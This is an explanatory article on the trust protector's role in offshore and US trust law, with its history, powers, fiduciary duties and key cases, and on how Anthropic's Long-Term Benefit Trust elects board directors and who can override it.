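# The trust protector in trust law and in the governance of AI companies

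## What a trust protector is and how the role developed

A trust protector is a person, company or committee that holds powers over a trust without acting as one of its trustees. The document that sets up the trust grants these powers, which commonly let the protector replace the trustees, block some of their decisions or change the trust's terms. Lawyers mostly use protectors in trusts that hold family wealth, and the role is best known in offshore financial centres such as Bermuda and the Cook Islands. The role is also relevant to companies, because a trust can hold voting shares. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, has given a trust the right to elect most of its board.

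### One family's trust

In a trust, one person owns property for the good of someone else. The settlor creates the trust, writes its terms, and transfers the property to a trustee. The trustee becomes the legal owner but must use the property as the terms require for the beneficiaries, the people the settlor wanted to help.

Marshall (2013), in *Trusts & Estates Law*, recounts a family dispute that shows how this works and how it can go wrong. The dispute reached the Arkansas Supreme Court in 2006. Anne McEwen, the settlor, had created a trust that would divide a retirement account when she died, giving one third to her son Fred and two thirds to her daughter Kelsey. About five years later she replaced it with a separate trust for each child, and Kelsey acted as trustee of both. Fred had a costly nerve condition and used a wheelchair.

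As trustee of Fred's trust, Kelsey owed him a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to use her powers for his benefit and not her own. Trust law imposes this duty because the trustee makes the decisions while the beneficiary bears the consequences. Sitkoff (2004), in *An Agency Costs Theory of Trust Law*, argues that the law should keep the costs of separating these roles as low as the settlor's instructions allow.

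A beneficiary who thinks the trustee has broken the duty can sue. After Anne died, Kelsey asked a court to rule that the whole account was hers. Fred fought the claim and asked the court to remove her as trustee. The court let him keep his share but left Kelsey as trustee and awarded her $125,000 in legal fees. On appeal, the supreme court also refused to remove her, because in its view Fred had not developed his argument. But it sent the fee award back for a closer look at what work she had done as trustee. A dissenting justice pointed out that Kelsey, while trustee, had stopped making Fred's necessary health care payments.

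Anne was dead by then, but even a living settlor might not have been able to help. Marshall notes that in Arkansas a settlor can intervene in court only if she reserved a right that entitles her to do so.

If Anne had instead named a cousin as protector, with power to remove the trustee, Fred could have taken his complaint to the cousin, who could have replaced Kelsey with a bank without a lawsuit. Marshall draws roughly this lesson from the case. This would work only if the cousin were willing to act, and courts disagree about how far a protector has to. Some commentators also expect a protector to add fees and correspondence, while others answer that protectors act only occasionally and that one timely veto can save the cost of a court case.

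The cousin's powers could have gone well beyond removal. The usual ones are:

- to remove trustees and appoint new ones, which Farrer & Co's *The role of protectors in offshore trusts* describes as often the most critical power;
- to consent to or veto the trustees' decisions, for instance on payments to beneficiaries;
- to amend the terms, often to keep up with tax law;
- to move the trust to another jurisdiction, by changing the law that governs it or the place where the trustees run it.

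Some protectors can also add or exclude beneficiaries, or end the trust. Very few of these powers come automatically with the title. The law firm Kennedys explains that Bermuda's legislation lists powers a settlor may grant to someone else but does not itself grant them, so a protector there has only the powers given in the trust document. Huber writes in *Trust Protectors*, an article for estate lawyers, that the name has no inherent meaning and that no rule obliges a protector to protect anything.

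### Protectors, advisers and enforcers

A protector can have a great deal of influence over a trust without being a trustee, because the protector neither owns the property nor runs it from day to day. Lawmakers in the British Virgin Islands rewrote their statute to make this clearer. Under the version in the Virgin Islands' *Trustee Act* (2020), a person did not become a trustee merely by using certain listed powers, such as removing trustees or withholding consent, but the list omitted the powers to add and exclude beneficiaries. Under the replacement, which Mondaq reproduces, nobody becomes a trustee just by holding the listed powers unless trust property is vested in them.

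An adviser who directs investments does part of the trustee's job. If Anne had left a family business, she could have had a bank hold the shares while an adviser told the bank when to sell and how to vote. Huber would use "trust advisor" for someone with these trustee-like powers and "trust protector" for someone with powers that trustees do not normally have, such as rewriting the terms. Statutes use these terms less consistently. In the Cook Islands, an "advisor" gives advice that the trustee is free to ignore. In South Dakota, an advisor can take over investment decisions entirely, and a trustee who follows the advisor's direction is not liable for any resulting loss.

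An enforcer has a different job, which is to take trustees to court if they ignore the trust's terms. Fred could sue because he was a beneficiary. If Anne had left her money to keep a private collection of paintings together, there might have been no beneficiary who could sue. A trust like this, set up to pursue a stated aim instead of benefiting named people, is called a purpose trust. Trustees who ignore the aim wrong no particular person, so someone else needs the right to sue. A public official such as the attorney general can enforce a charitable trust, but other purpose trusts need an enforcer. In the British Virgin Islands, the enforcer has both the power and the duty to enforce the trust and cannot also be its trustee. If the post is empty and unlikely to be filled soon, local professional trustees must tell the Attorney General, who then has ninety days to ask the court to appoint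 someone.

Delaware leaves more to the settlor. Under section 3556 of its trust law, as published by Counsel Stack, a purpose trust is valid without any beneficiary as long as its purpose is attainable. The terms can name an enforcer. If they don't, or if the last enforcer becomes unwilling or unable to serve, the Court of Chancery, the state court that hears trust and company disputes, can appoint one. Someone whose interest in the purpose goes beyond that of the general public may ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, though the terms can take this right away. The terms can also give the enforcer, or some other person, the exclusive right to sue to enforce the trust. A neighbouring section, in Justia's *2025 Delaware Code* (2025), lets the settlor sue as well and designate others to do so.

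Delaware adopted a rule in 2025 that an enforcer is a fiduciary unless the trust's terms provide otherwise, according to Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025). The governor signed the bill on 21 August 2025, and according to BillTrack50 (2025) it applies to all trusts, regardless of when they were created. The bill also changed the procedure for amending a trust by consent. If a purpose trust has enforcers but no beneficiary, each enforcer must now agree to the change or state in writing that they do not object. Unless the terms override that requirement, an enforcer of such a trust has something close to a protector's veto.

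### Offshore invention or old adviser

In the usual account, the protector is an offshore invention. Huber dates its rise to the 1980s, when Americans began putting assets into foreign trusts to keep them from creditors. They were handing property to a professional trustee they did not know, often in an unfamiliar country, so they named a friend or a lawyer at home as protector, with power to replace the trustee or move the trust elsewhere. Marshall gives much the same account but sets it in the 1990s, when nearly every US state refused to let people shelter their own assets in trusts for themselves.

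Both dates seem too late. Kennedys, citing a 2023 judgment of Bermuda's Court of Appeal, says protectors have featured in offshore trusts for 40 to 50 years, which takes them back to the 1970s or early 1980s. Marshall mentions a 1982 decision in which a federal court in Puerto Rico upheld a power to replace an offshore trustee without asking a judge. Americans with creditors were also not the only people who used protectors. Kennedys reports a suggestion that tax laws like the UK's deterred settlors from acting as trustees of their own foreign trusts, so they looked for another way to keep some influence.

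Bove, an American trust lawyer, rejects the view that the protector originated offshore. He points to hundreds of reported American and British cases about trust "advisors", going back nearly a century, and argues that "protector" is a new name for the same role. This matters in practice because, if he is right, the old cases apply to protectors. Bove thinks lawyers who believe in an offshore origin have too readily accepted the offshore position that a protector owes no fiduciary duty.

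Marshall argues that protectors differ from the earlier trust advisers, but reports that most commentators consider the role the same. Marshall objects that those commentators rely on a 1965 article, *Trust Advisers*, which never uses the word "protector". This does little to weaken their view, since Bove already grants that the name is recent. Marshall's better argument is that advisers historically directed investments, whereas protectors can remove trustees, amend the terms or end the trust, and Marshall finds no history of advisers doing those things.

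The earliest protector statute discussed here, the Cook Islands' *International Trusts Amendment Act 1989*, defined a protector as someone with a power capable of directing a trustee in matters where the trustee has a discretion. That is very nearly the old definition of an adviser, but the Act also included anyone who can appoint or dismiss trustees. The definition partly supports both Bove's and Marshall's accounts. Bove seems right that outsiders were directing trustees long before anyone called them protectors, and Marshall seems right that the power to replace the trustee, or rewrite the trust, makes for a different and stronger office. History alone can't settle how much of the adviser's duty came with the adviser's powers.

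### The first statutes

The Cook Islands' *International Trusts Act 1984* did not define a protector, although it already allowed purpose trusts with a named person to enforce them. An amendment of 8 September 1989 added the protector to the law. The American Bar Association treats that amendment as the first law of its kind designed to shield trust assets from creditors, and counts at least twenty jurisdictions with such laws by 2018. On 21 November 1996, the islands' parliament passed the *International Trusts Amendment Act 1995-96*, which gave protectors a separate part of the law and allowed them to remove and appoint trustees unless the trust document provided otherwise.

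The British Virgin Islands followed the Cook Islands act of 1989 with a section that took effect on 1 November 1993, and replaced that section on 9 July 2021. The Cook Islands act already provided that a trust stayed valid even if the settlor kept the power to revoke it, amend it or direct the trustee. This contradicts the Mondaq article's claim that the British Virgin Islands were the first financial centre to legislate for settlors who keep powers over their trusts.

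In the United States, the South Dakota Legislature's *An Act to provide for directed trusts* (1997) defined a protector as "any disinterested third party" whose appointment the trust document provided for. The suggested powers were to amend the trust for tax reasons or because the law had changed, to raise or lower beneficiaries' shares, and to modify powers of appointment, which are rights to choose who receives trust property. Such amendments could not add a beneficiary the settlor had not provided for. The Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1078* (1999) copied the act almost word for word. The governor signed it on 24 March 1999, and it took effect on 1 July. One of its few additions was that protectors should use their discretion "in the best interests of the trust".

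Whether South Dakota was the first state with a protector statute depends on what counts as one. Marshall's list of protector statutes dates a Delaware section to 1986, though it's unclear whether that section originally mentioned protectors. According to an explanation of a later South Dakota bill on RegAlert, other jurisdictions recognised directed trusts, in which someone other than the trustee makes certain decisions, before South Dakota did.

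The reasons for having a trust protector had changed by the time the idea reached the United States. Idaho's sponsors worried that a settlor cannot amend an irrevocable trust, and that a trust lasting many decades would conflict with tax laws nobody had foreseen when she signed it. They did not mention the earlier concern about unfamiliar trustees in distant countries. Stetson University's *Trust Protectors* counts at least 38 states that now have statutes using "trust protector", "trust advisor" or a similar term.

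### The settlor's dilemma

A settlor who keeps no control must rely on the trustee's honesty and competence, and the beneficiaries' main remedy is an expensive lawsuit. But if she keeps too much control, she may not have really given the property away. According to the Mondaq article, a settlor under English law can reserve so many powers that only a bare trust remains, with the trustee holding the assets for her alone. Commentators agree there must be a limit, but few cases show where it is. A court may also find that the trust is a sham because the settlor and trustee signed the papers but never meant to follow them. Lee (2018) lists sham among the grounds for attacking a trust's validity.

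A valid trust can still fail to achieve what the settlor wanted. Huber warns that if an American settlor keeps certain powers, such as the power to change who benefits, the property may count as part of her taxable estate when she dies. It is not entirely clear which powers are safe to keep, since he lists the power to replace trustees both among those that are hard to keep and among those a settlor can keep safely.

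Giving the powers to a protector can avoid this if the protector is someone other than the settlor. But Kennedys reports that the settlor is frequently the first protector. Cook Islands law has expressly allowed this since 1996, while South Dakota law refers to a "disinterested third party". Alper Law's *Protector vs. Trustee Roles in Cook Islands Trusts* describes the case of the Andersons, an American couple who were co-trustees and protectors of their own Cook Islands trust. A US district court found that as protectors they still had control, and held them in contempt. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed. Cook Islands courts will not enforce a foreign judgment against a protector if it conflicts with the islands' trust law, but that does little to help a protector who is within an American court's jurisdiction.

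Alper Law advises giving the protector only negative powers, such as vetoes, and having the role pass to someone outside the United States once a court starts applying pressure. This makes the claim that the settlor has lost control more believable, mainly because she does have less control. A settlor who wanted a protector because she did not know the trustee then has to rely on a second person she cannot direct.

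## What powers protectors hold and what duties bind them

A settlor who cannot direct her protector relies on the courts to stop him from misusing his position. The duties the courts impose on him vary with the trust's wording and the power he is using.

### Replacing the trustees

In 1994 a dispute in Bermuda over the power to replace trustees could have affected who controlled a multi-billion dollar drug company. Curt Engelhorn was the largest shareholder in Corange, which owned the pharmaceutical group Boehringer Mannheim, and two trusts he had set up held almost 30 percent of Corange. The trusts' protector, the German lawyer Jurgen von Knieriem, replaced the trustee, Bermuda Trust Company, with another firm. The old trustee questioned the change, though it told the court it only wanted directions. According to The Royal Gazette's *Judge upholds right to replace trustees*, the judge ruled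 that von Knieriem had validly appointed the new firm.

*In the Matter of H Settlement* (Hargun, 2019), a judgment by Bermuda's then chief justice, cites *Von Knieriem v Bermuda Trust Company* for the rule that a protector's power to remove and appoint trustees is fiduciary. A protector can therefore replace a competent trustee if he honestly believes that another would serve the beneficiaries better, but not because the new trustee has promised work to the protector's law firm. This limit matters because a trustee who fears dismissal may follow the protector's wishes on matters the protector has no right to decide, such as how to vote the trust's shares.

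### Rewriting the terms

A protector's power to amend a trust can change the outcome of a lawsuit that has already begun. Zaven Minassian, a Florida settlor, left a trust that supported his wife for life, with the remainder going to his children. After he died in 2010, the children sued his wife, who was the trustee, for mismanaging it. She replied that they had no right to sue because their money would come from new trusts, which would not exist until she died. The trial judge found the trust's wording unclear and let the case continue.

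The wife then used a clause in the trust to appoint the lawyer who had drafted its terms as protector, and he amended them to support her reading. The trial judge struck down the amendment because he ruled that the original meaning was clear, although he had earlier found it unclear.

The appeal court reversed the trial judge. In *Paula Minassian v. Rebecca Rachins and Rick Minassian*, Warner (2014) rejected the children's argument that trustees may not delegate their discretion, because the settlor, not a trustee, had delegated the power. She also rejected their argument that Florida's statutory procedures were the only way to change a trust, since another section of the same law lets a settlor give someone else a power to modify it. The trust let the protector correct ambiguities if he was furthering the settlor's probable wishes. The protector testified, without contradiction, that Minassian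 had wanted separate trusts and had expected his children to sue.

The decision gives a protector broad discretion, particularly one whom a party to the lawsuit chose and who is correcting his own drafting. But the amendment protected the wife less than she had hoped. A brief by the legal research service Midpage reports that in a later appeal the court left the amendment in place but held that the children could still challenge her conduct as trustee.

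### Refusing consent

Many trust documents require the protector's consent for certain steps by the trustees, but do not specify when he should refuse it. On the narrow view, the protector checks only whether the trustees' decision is proper, meaning that reasonable and well-informed trustees could make it. On the wide view, he decides independently and may refuse consent even if the trustees' decision is proper.

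The leading case concerns the X Trusts, which a businessman known only as Mr X and his relatives set up from the 1950s onwards. The trusts are worth billions of pounds and own a large stake in one company. Their trustees proposed to divide the property between two branches of the family, starting from a split of two thirds to one third. The protectors, two Jersey companies, were inclined to refuse consent. They thought the division unfair, could not tell whether it was revocable, and feared that the company's shares would lose value if the branches failed to coordinate their votes. A Bermuda court had already approved the outline of the plan as a proper use of the trustees' powers, so the protectors could block it only if the wide view was right.

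The Supreme Court of Bermuda adopted the narrow view in 2021, when Assistant Justice Kawaley decided *In the Matter of the X Trusts*. Later that year, a Jersey court considered the same question in another family's case, *Piedmont*, and adopted the wide view. Bermuda's Court of Appeal upheld Kawaley's ruling in February 2023 and held that *Piedmont* was wrongly decided. On 19 March 2026, the Privy Council, which hears final appeals from Bermuda, unanimously reversed both Bermuda rulings.

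The argument for the narrow view goes like this:

1. The trust document gives the trustees alone the power to deal with the property, so the protector's role is secondary.
2. The protector owes his duties to the beneficiaries, and what they can demand of the trustees is a lawful decision.
3. A protector who checks that the decision is lawful has therefore protected everything they are entitled to. If he also weighs its merits, he becomes the final decision-maker, which the trustees are supposed to be.
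4. So unless the document clearly gives him a larger role, he must consent to any proper decision.

The best argument for this view is probably that it avoids deadlock. A court can settle a dispute between the trustees and the protector about whether a decision is lawful, but it may have no basis for choosing between them if both have made lawful decisions and simply disagree.

The argument for the wide view starts from the wording:

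1. The document forbids the trustees to act without consent, and does not limit the protector's reasons for withholding it.
2. The law does not usually add such a limit. For example, a landlord whose lease requires his consent before a tenant keeps a pet need not be reasonable about it, unless the lease or a statute requires him to be.
3. A protector who is a fiduciary must be loyal to the beneficiaries and use his veto for its proper purpose. Neither duty stops him from considering whether a proposal is wise.
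4. So he may refuse a proper decision that he honestly believes is bad for the beneficiaries.

Sir Michael Birt, the judge in *Piedmont*, gave what seems to be the best argument for this view. Settlors often choose a friend or adviser as protector, but if a protector's only job were to check legality, a trust lawyer would be a better choice, and the court can check legality anyway. He gave the example of trustees who want to pay a large sum to a young grandchild. That might well be rational, but it is the sort of payment a settlor would want her protector to be able to stop.

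Suppose trustees own a family brewery and a rival offers £40 million for it. The trustees get an independent valuation of £38 million, consult the family, and decide to sell because almost all the trust's money is in one business. The protector, who used to run the brewery's finances, agrees that the price is fair today but thinks a new site opening next year will make the business worth much more.

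On the narrow view the protector has to consent, because reasonable trustees could decide to sell. If the trustees had never considered the new site, their decision might not be properly informed, and he could refuse on either view. On the wide view he can block the sale even though they considered the new site. The trustees could then try to persuade him, wait a year or propose selling only half. If he is wrong and the brewery fails, the beneficiaries bear the loss unless they can show that he broke a duty to them, for instance by being careless as a paid professional.

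Even on the wide view, the protector could not refuse consent on the ground that his son wanted to buy the brewery. Birt added that a protector must not announce that he will consent only to the plan he prefers, and should often accept a decision he would not have made himself.

In the Privy Council's judgment in *A and 6 others (Appellants) v C and 13 others (Respondents)*, Briggs and Richards (2026) wrote that the analysis should start with what limits the trust documents placed on the protectors, not with a choice between two fixed roles. They found no express limits on the vetoes and concluded that the protectors' duties as fiduciaries and paid professionals were compatible with the wide view.

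Other clauses supported the wide view. The protectors could give up their powers permanently, which would be odd if their job was to watch for unlawful conduct. If joint protectors disagreed, the trustees could go ahead after listening to them, so on the narrow view the trustees could take a step that one protector thought unlawful. The trustees needed consent only for capital payments and dealings with certain shares, but a settlor who wanted a check on legality would presumably want it to cover more of the trustees' decisions.

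Briggs and Richards also rejected the premise that beneficiaries are entitled only to a lawful decision by the trustees. They reasoned that if a settlor makes trustees and protectors work together, the beneficiaries' rights come from the whole arrangement. Both sides accepted that a settlor could expressly choose the wide view, and it is hard to see how she could if that premise were true.

Their answer on deadlock is less satisfying. They accepted that deadlock could happen, but called it a deliberate part of the structure and told both sides to look for common ground. Birt had left open whether a court could break a deadlock that was harming the beneficiaries. Kawaley noted that Bermuda's courts have a broader statutory power than English courts to help in such a case. According to Mondaq's *In the Representation of Summit Services*, Jersey's court has since faced such a deadlock and approved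 the trustee's decision after the protector refused consent.

Doherty, in *The role of the protector*, also worries about cost, since protectors may now have to follow the same rigorous process as trustees. The Privy Council had heard no evidence that this would add much cost, and thought any increase would be small for trusts as large as these.

Bermuda courts now start from the wide view when a protector is a fiduciary and the trust has a standard consent clause with no further instructions. A settlor can still choose the narrow view by writing it into the trust. Cayman Compass' *Privy Council ruling has major implications for Cayman's trusts* (2026) predicts that the decision will affect other offshore centres, including Cayman, where the Privy Council is also the final court of appeal. American courts do not have to follow the decision.

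### Whether a protector is a fiduciary

Everyone in the X Trusts case agreed that the protectors were fiduciaries. Not every protector is one, and some trust documents state that the protector is not. Offshore judges have been stricter about such clauses than Bove suggests in criticizing the offshore position.

In a 2013 Bermuda case that Briggs and Richards describe, a protector who was also the main beneficiary refused to let another beneficiary see the trust's accounts. Under the trust's terms, he owed no fiduciary duty and was not liable for anything short of fraud or dishonesty. The court held that he still had to decide in the interests of the trust and its beneficiaries. In a Jersey case reported on Mondaq, the court held that a similar clause only freed the protector from having to consider using his powers. If he did use them, he had to act in good faith and not for his own benefit.

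American law relies more on statutes. Section 808 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law for the states, presumes that a person with the power to direct a trust is a fiduciary, unless that person is a beneficiary. According to the official comment, which Warner quotes, a settlor can provide otherwise. Delaware's section 3313 similarly treats anyone with authority to direct or veto a trustee's decisions as a fiduciary when using it, unless the trust's terms make the role nonfiduciary. The section expressly covers protectors.

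The Uniform Directed Trust Act of 2017, a later and stricter model law, gives the holder of a "power of direction" the same duties as a trustee in a similar position. The settlor can relax those duties only as far as she could relax a trustee's. As defined in the version published by the Florida Senate, powers of direction include powers over investments and distributions and the power to amend or terminate a trust.

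The 2017 Act does not impose a trustee's duties on a protector whose only power is to appoint or remove trustees. He may still owe fiduciary duties under the trust's terms or other state law. Bermuda's courts have held that the same power is fiduciary.

Missouri draws a similar line within a single statute. Under the Missouri Revised Statutes' *Powers to direct* (2021), a protector is a fiduciary unless the trust's terms provide otherwise. A protector who can direct or veto decisions about investments or payments generally has a trustee's duties when using that power, but not when removing trustees or amending the trust's terms. This distinction makes some sense because vetoing a sale is part of the trustees' work, unlike replacing the trustees, though replacing them can affect the beneficiaries just as much.

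### Whether a protector must monitor the trustees

A protector with a veto usually finds out about important decisions because the trustees have to ask him, but one who can only remove trustees may hear nothing until the money is gone. Robert McLean's family said something like this happened in his case.

A car accident in 1996 left McLean quadriplegic. His lawyer, Michael Ponder, won a large settlement, which went into a trust with Ponder as protector. When the first trustees resigned in 1999, Ponder appointed replacements who had referred clients to him, including Patrick Davis, the lawyer who had referred McLean. In the summer of 2000, McLean and another lawyer allegedly warned Ponder that the trustees were misspending the money. Ponder resigned a year later without having removed any of them, and the trust sued him in 2004.

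The trust's terms gave Ponder his authority "in a fiduciary capacity" but did not tell him to supervise anyone. The trial court dismissed the claim against him, but in 2009 the appeal court revived it in *McLean v. Davis* and sent the case back for the trial court to decide what duties Ponder owed and to whom. According to the Missouri Court of Appeals' opinion in *Robert T. McLean Irrevocable Trust U/A/D March 31, 1999 v. Ponder* (2013), the trial judge then found that Ponder had no obligation to monitor the trustees but could not simply ignore conduct that threatened the purposes of the trust. Ponder still won, and the appeal court affirmed. Midpage attributes the result to the trust's failure to prove damages.

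The 2009 decision established only that such a claim could go ahead, though lawyers sometimes cite it as a warning to passive protectors. In a case the protector won, a trial judge drew a more useful distinction between failing to look for problems and ignoring a warning, and it still seems sensible. A fiduciary protector who can remove trustees should at least consider doing so if someone brings him evidence of theft. The Jersey ruling on nonfiduciary clauses also implies that a protector ordinarily has a duty to consider using his powers.

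The 2017 Act does not require the people it covers to monitor trustees unless the trust's terms do. Under Missouri's current statute, the trustee has to give a protector information only on request, so a protector who never asks may never learn of a problem. A settlor who wants someone to monitor the trustee needs to write that duty into the trust, along with a right to regular reports.

### Removing a protector

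The trust's terms may let someone dismiss the protector, a power the Missouri Revised Statutes list among those a settlor can grant. Otherwise, the trustees or beneficiaries can ask a court to remove the protector.

*In the matter of FA Trust and FB Trust* (Hargun, 2021) concerned a protector who was an American lawyer. An undercover journalist had recorded him advising a supposed representative of a West African minister on how to hide the source of questionable money, and a New York disciplinary committee publicly censured him. When the trustee said it would ask him to resign, he answered that he would replace the trustee. Two weeks later the court suspended his power to do so until it had decided the case.

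Hargun held that a court can remove a protector, without finding that he did anything wrong, if keeping him would harm the running of the trust. The main consideration is the beneficiaries' welfare. This is essentially the test for removing a trustee, which dates from an 1884 Privy Council decision. An Isle of Man court had reserved removal for "exceptional circumstances", but Hargun followed a Guernsey court that rejected such a strict test. According to the law firm Carey Olsen, he found that the censure, the protector's failure to report it promptly and his threat to replace the trustee had seriously damaged their relationship. Walkers' *Removal Of A Protector* (2025) reports that Guernsey's court recently confirmed its own power to remove a protector.

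A protector can also lose his post by being too loyal to the settlor. In 2012 a Jersey court removed a protector after his relations with the beneficiaries broke down, and blamed the breakdown on his belief that he was the guardian of the settlors' wishes. The court said his main duty was to the beneficiaries. This is slightly at odds with *Piedmont*, where Birt thought settlors appoint protectors partly to make sure that trustees respect the settlors' wishes. The two rulings are compatible if a protector may use what he knows of the settlor's wishes to judge what is good for the beneficiaries, but may not enforce those wishes against the beneficiaries' interests.

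Courts can also appoint a protector when the post is vacant. In the H Settlement, the terms required two original protectors to act jointly, but one of them named a successor alone in 1997, and that successor later named another. In 2019 Hargun declared both appointments invalid, appointed two lawyers as protectors and gave the trustee power to fill any future vacancy. He relied on an Isle of Man decision in which a judge said that, as a last resort, a court could exercise a protector's fiduciary powers itself.

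Much of this authority depends on the protector being a fiduciary. *Lewin on Trusts*, a standard English textbook that Hargun cites, bases the court's power to remove a protector on the protector's fiduciary role. A settlor who frees her protector from fiduciary duties may therefore make him harder to remove. However, the textbooks cited in the 2013 Bermuda case say that courts can step in when a protector refuses consent, even if he has no fiduciary duties.

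## How Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works and who can override it

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a Delaware purpose trust that holds a single share in the company. The share has no claim on profits, but it lets the trustees choose most of Anthropic's directors. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue its trustees, so other people hold powers over Anthropic's trustees. The company's stock market listing in November 2026 seems to have changed who those people are.

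### From one share to the board

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance the interests of stockholders, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. When it introduced the trust in 2023, Anthropic argued that this legal form was not enough, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so directors still have the most reason to please stockholders. The company therefore gave some of the stockholders' power to people with no financial interest in the company.

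The trustees exercise that power through Class T stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, this stock generally lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. The board chooses and oversees the chief executive, who runs the company with the other managers. Trustees who want Anthropic to be more cautious therefore have to find directors who agree with them, and those directors have to persuade the managers or replace them.

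The trustees gained the right to elect a majority of the board in stages. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who had drafted the arrangement for Anthropic, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the trustees would start by electing one of five directors and eventually elect three. The board now has seven seats, and Zinner reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) that the trustees have had the right to fill four of them since February 2026.

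According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the S-1 expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise, but they influence the company mainly by choosing directors. In 2023 Anthropic expected them to focus on rare, extreme risks, for example by making sure managers had good reason to test future models for catastrophic dangers before trying to be first to market.

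The trustees also have a right to advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis of the company's charter shortly before the listing, gives the examples of Anthropic transferring a sufficiently capable model and a majority of its shares changing hands. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. That seems right only indirectly, because the notice right is not a veto but gives the trustees time to ask their directors to stop a transfer.

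For everything else, the trustees depend on a separate agreement with Anthropic. Morley and colleagues write that it lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

Four seats out of seven may also give the trustees less control than it appears. In early October 2026 one of the four was empty, because Jay Kreps had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan held the other three. The charter at that time let Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties, so he would normally have decided a three-to-three split. Zinner also reports that one of the trust's four seats requires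 an additional approval. If whoever gives that approval disagrees with the trustees, the trustees can freely fill only three seats, which is not a majority.

### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, much as the directors of a nonprofit hospital do. Trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals, so their colleagues must decide each year whether to keep them.

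The company has a say in these appointments but cannot vote on them. Under the 2023 terms, the trustees had to consult the directors and the chief executive before appointing anyone. According to Zinner, the trustees now decide by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on KSL, explains that Nasdaq would usually require independent directors to handle nominations. The company is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company".

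Four people were serving when the company listed, and the fifth seat was vacant. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, gives their backgrounds:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026.
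- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist whose appointment Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported in October.

Shah is the only one of the original five trustees still serving. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, had joined, but by late October he was no longer a trustee. Unlike Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, none of the current four is known mainly for work on AI safety. They may therefore have to rely heavily on the company's staff or outside advisers to judge whether a model is dangerous.

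The trust also has an administrative trustee, a Delaware institution whose narrow powers help keep the trust under Delaware law. The administrative trustee has no part in choosing directors.

### The 2023 failsafe

A group that picks its own successors could go wrong with nobody in a position to correct it. The trust's designers dealt with this by giving others the power to change its terms. Morley and colleagues list three ways to make a major amendment:

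1. The trustees and the stockholders agree to it.
2. The trustees and the directors agree to it, but only until the trustees gain the power to elect most of the board.
3. A supermajority of stockholders agrees to it, whether or not the trustees do.

The time limit on the second route makes sense because, without it, trustees who had chosen most of the directors would be negotiating largely with people they had picked. The third route matters most for the trust's independence. The lawyers called it "a kind of failsafe" that protected stockholders against the trustees.

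Under the trust agreement, the company could also sue to enforce the trust, and so could groups of stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. This gives them the role of enforcer, which Delaware law provides for in purpose trusts. It is a much narrower power than amendment, because a stockholder who sues has to show that the trustees broke the agreement's terms, whereas a supermajority can amend those terms without showing any wrongdoing.

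In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman argued that the failsafe could defeat the purpose of the trust. Stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. Stockholders would have the most reason to use the failsafe when caution is expensive, which is also when the trust matters most.

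Anthropic explained in 2023 that it included the failsafe because the trust was an experiment and it thought anyone was unlikely to get such a design right on the first try. If only the trustees could approve changes, a serious mistake might become permanent. To stop stockholders from undoing the trust too easily, the required supermajority would grow as the trustees gained power, since by then the company would have more experience and the stakes would be higher.

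Both arguments depend on the size of the supermajority. A few large investors might be able to remove the trust after one bad quarter if 60 percent of the votes were enough, but anyone with slightly more than 15 percent could block them if 85 percent were needed. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses a language model to check its entries, lists a threshold of 85 percent of the voting power in an older charter from November 2025 onwards, and an alternative route that included 75 percent of the founders' voting stock. If those figures are right, outside investors would have found it hard to abolish the trust without the founders' help, and Stein-Perlman's title overstates the problem. He was still right that outsiders had no good way to judge the trust's strength while the terms were secret.

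In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper that favored Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of the company's investors could terminate Anthropic's arrangement.

By October the charter no longer had a provision that let stockholders override the trustees, according to loops. It allowed the Class T share to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the trustees and of supermajorities of several classes of stockholders. loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. The charter also referred to an unpublished voting agreement that the trust appeared to have signed, and loops said this agreement might limit whom the trustees can appoint as directors.

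### The founders' and employees' shares

According to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, Anthropic asked its shareholders in September 2026 to approve a special class of stock for its founders. It filed its S-1 on 26 October. On 18 November it priced the IPO shares at $83 each and expected trading to start the next day (Anthropic, 2026). It announced on 20 November that the sale had closed (Anthropic, 2026).

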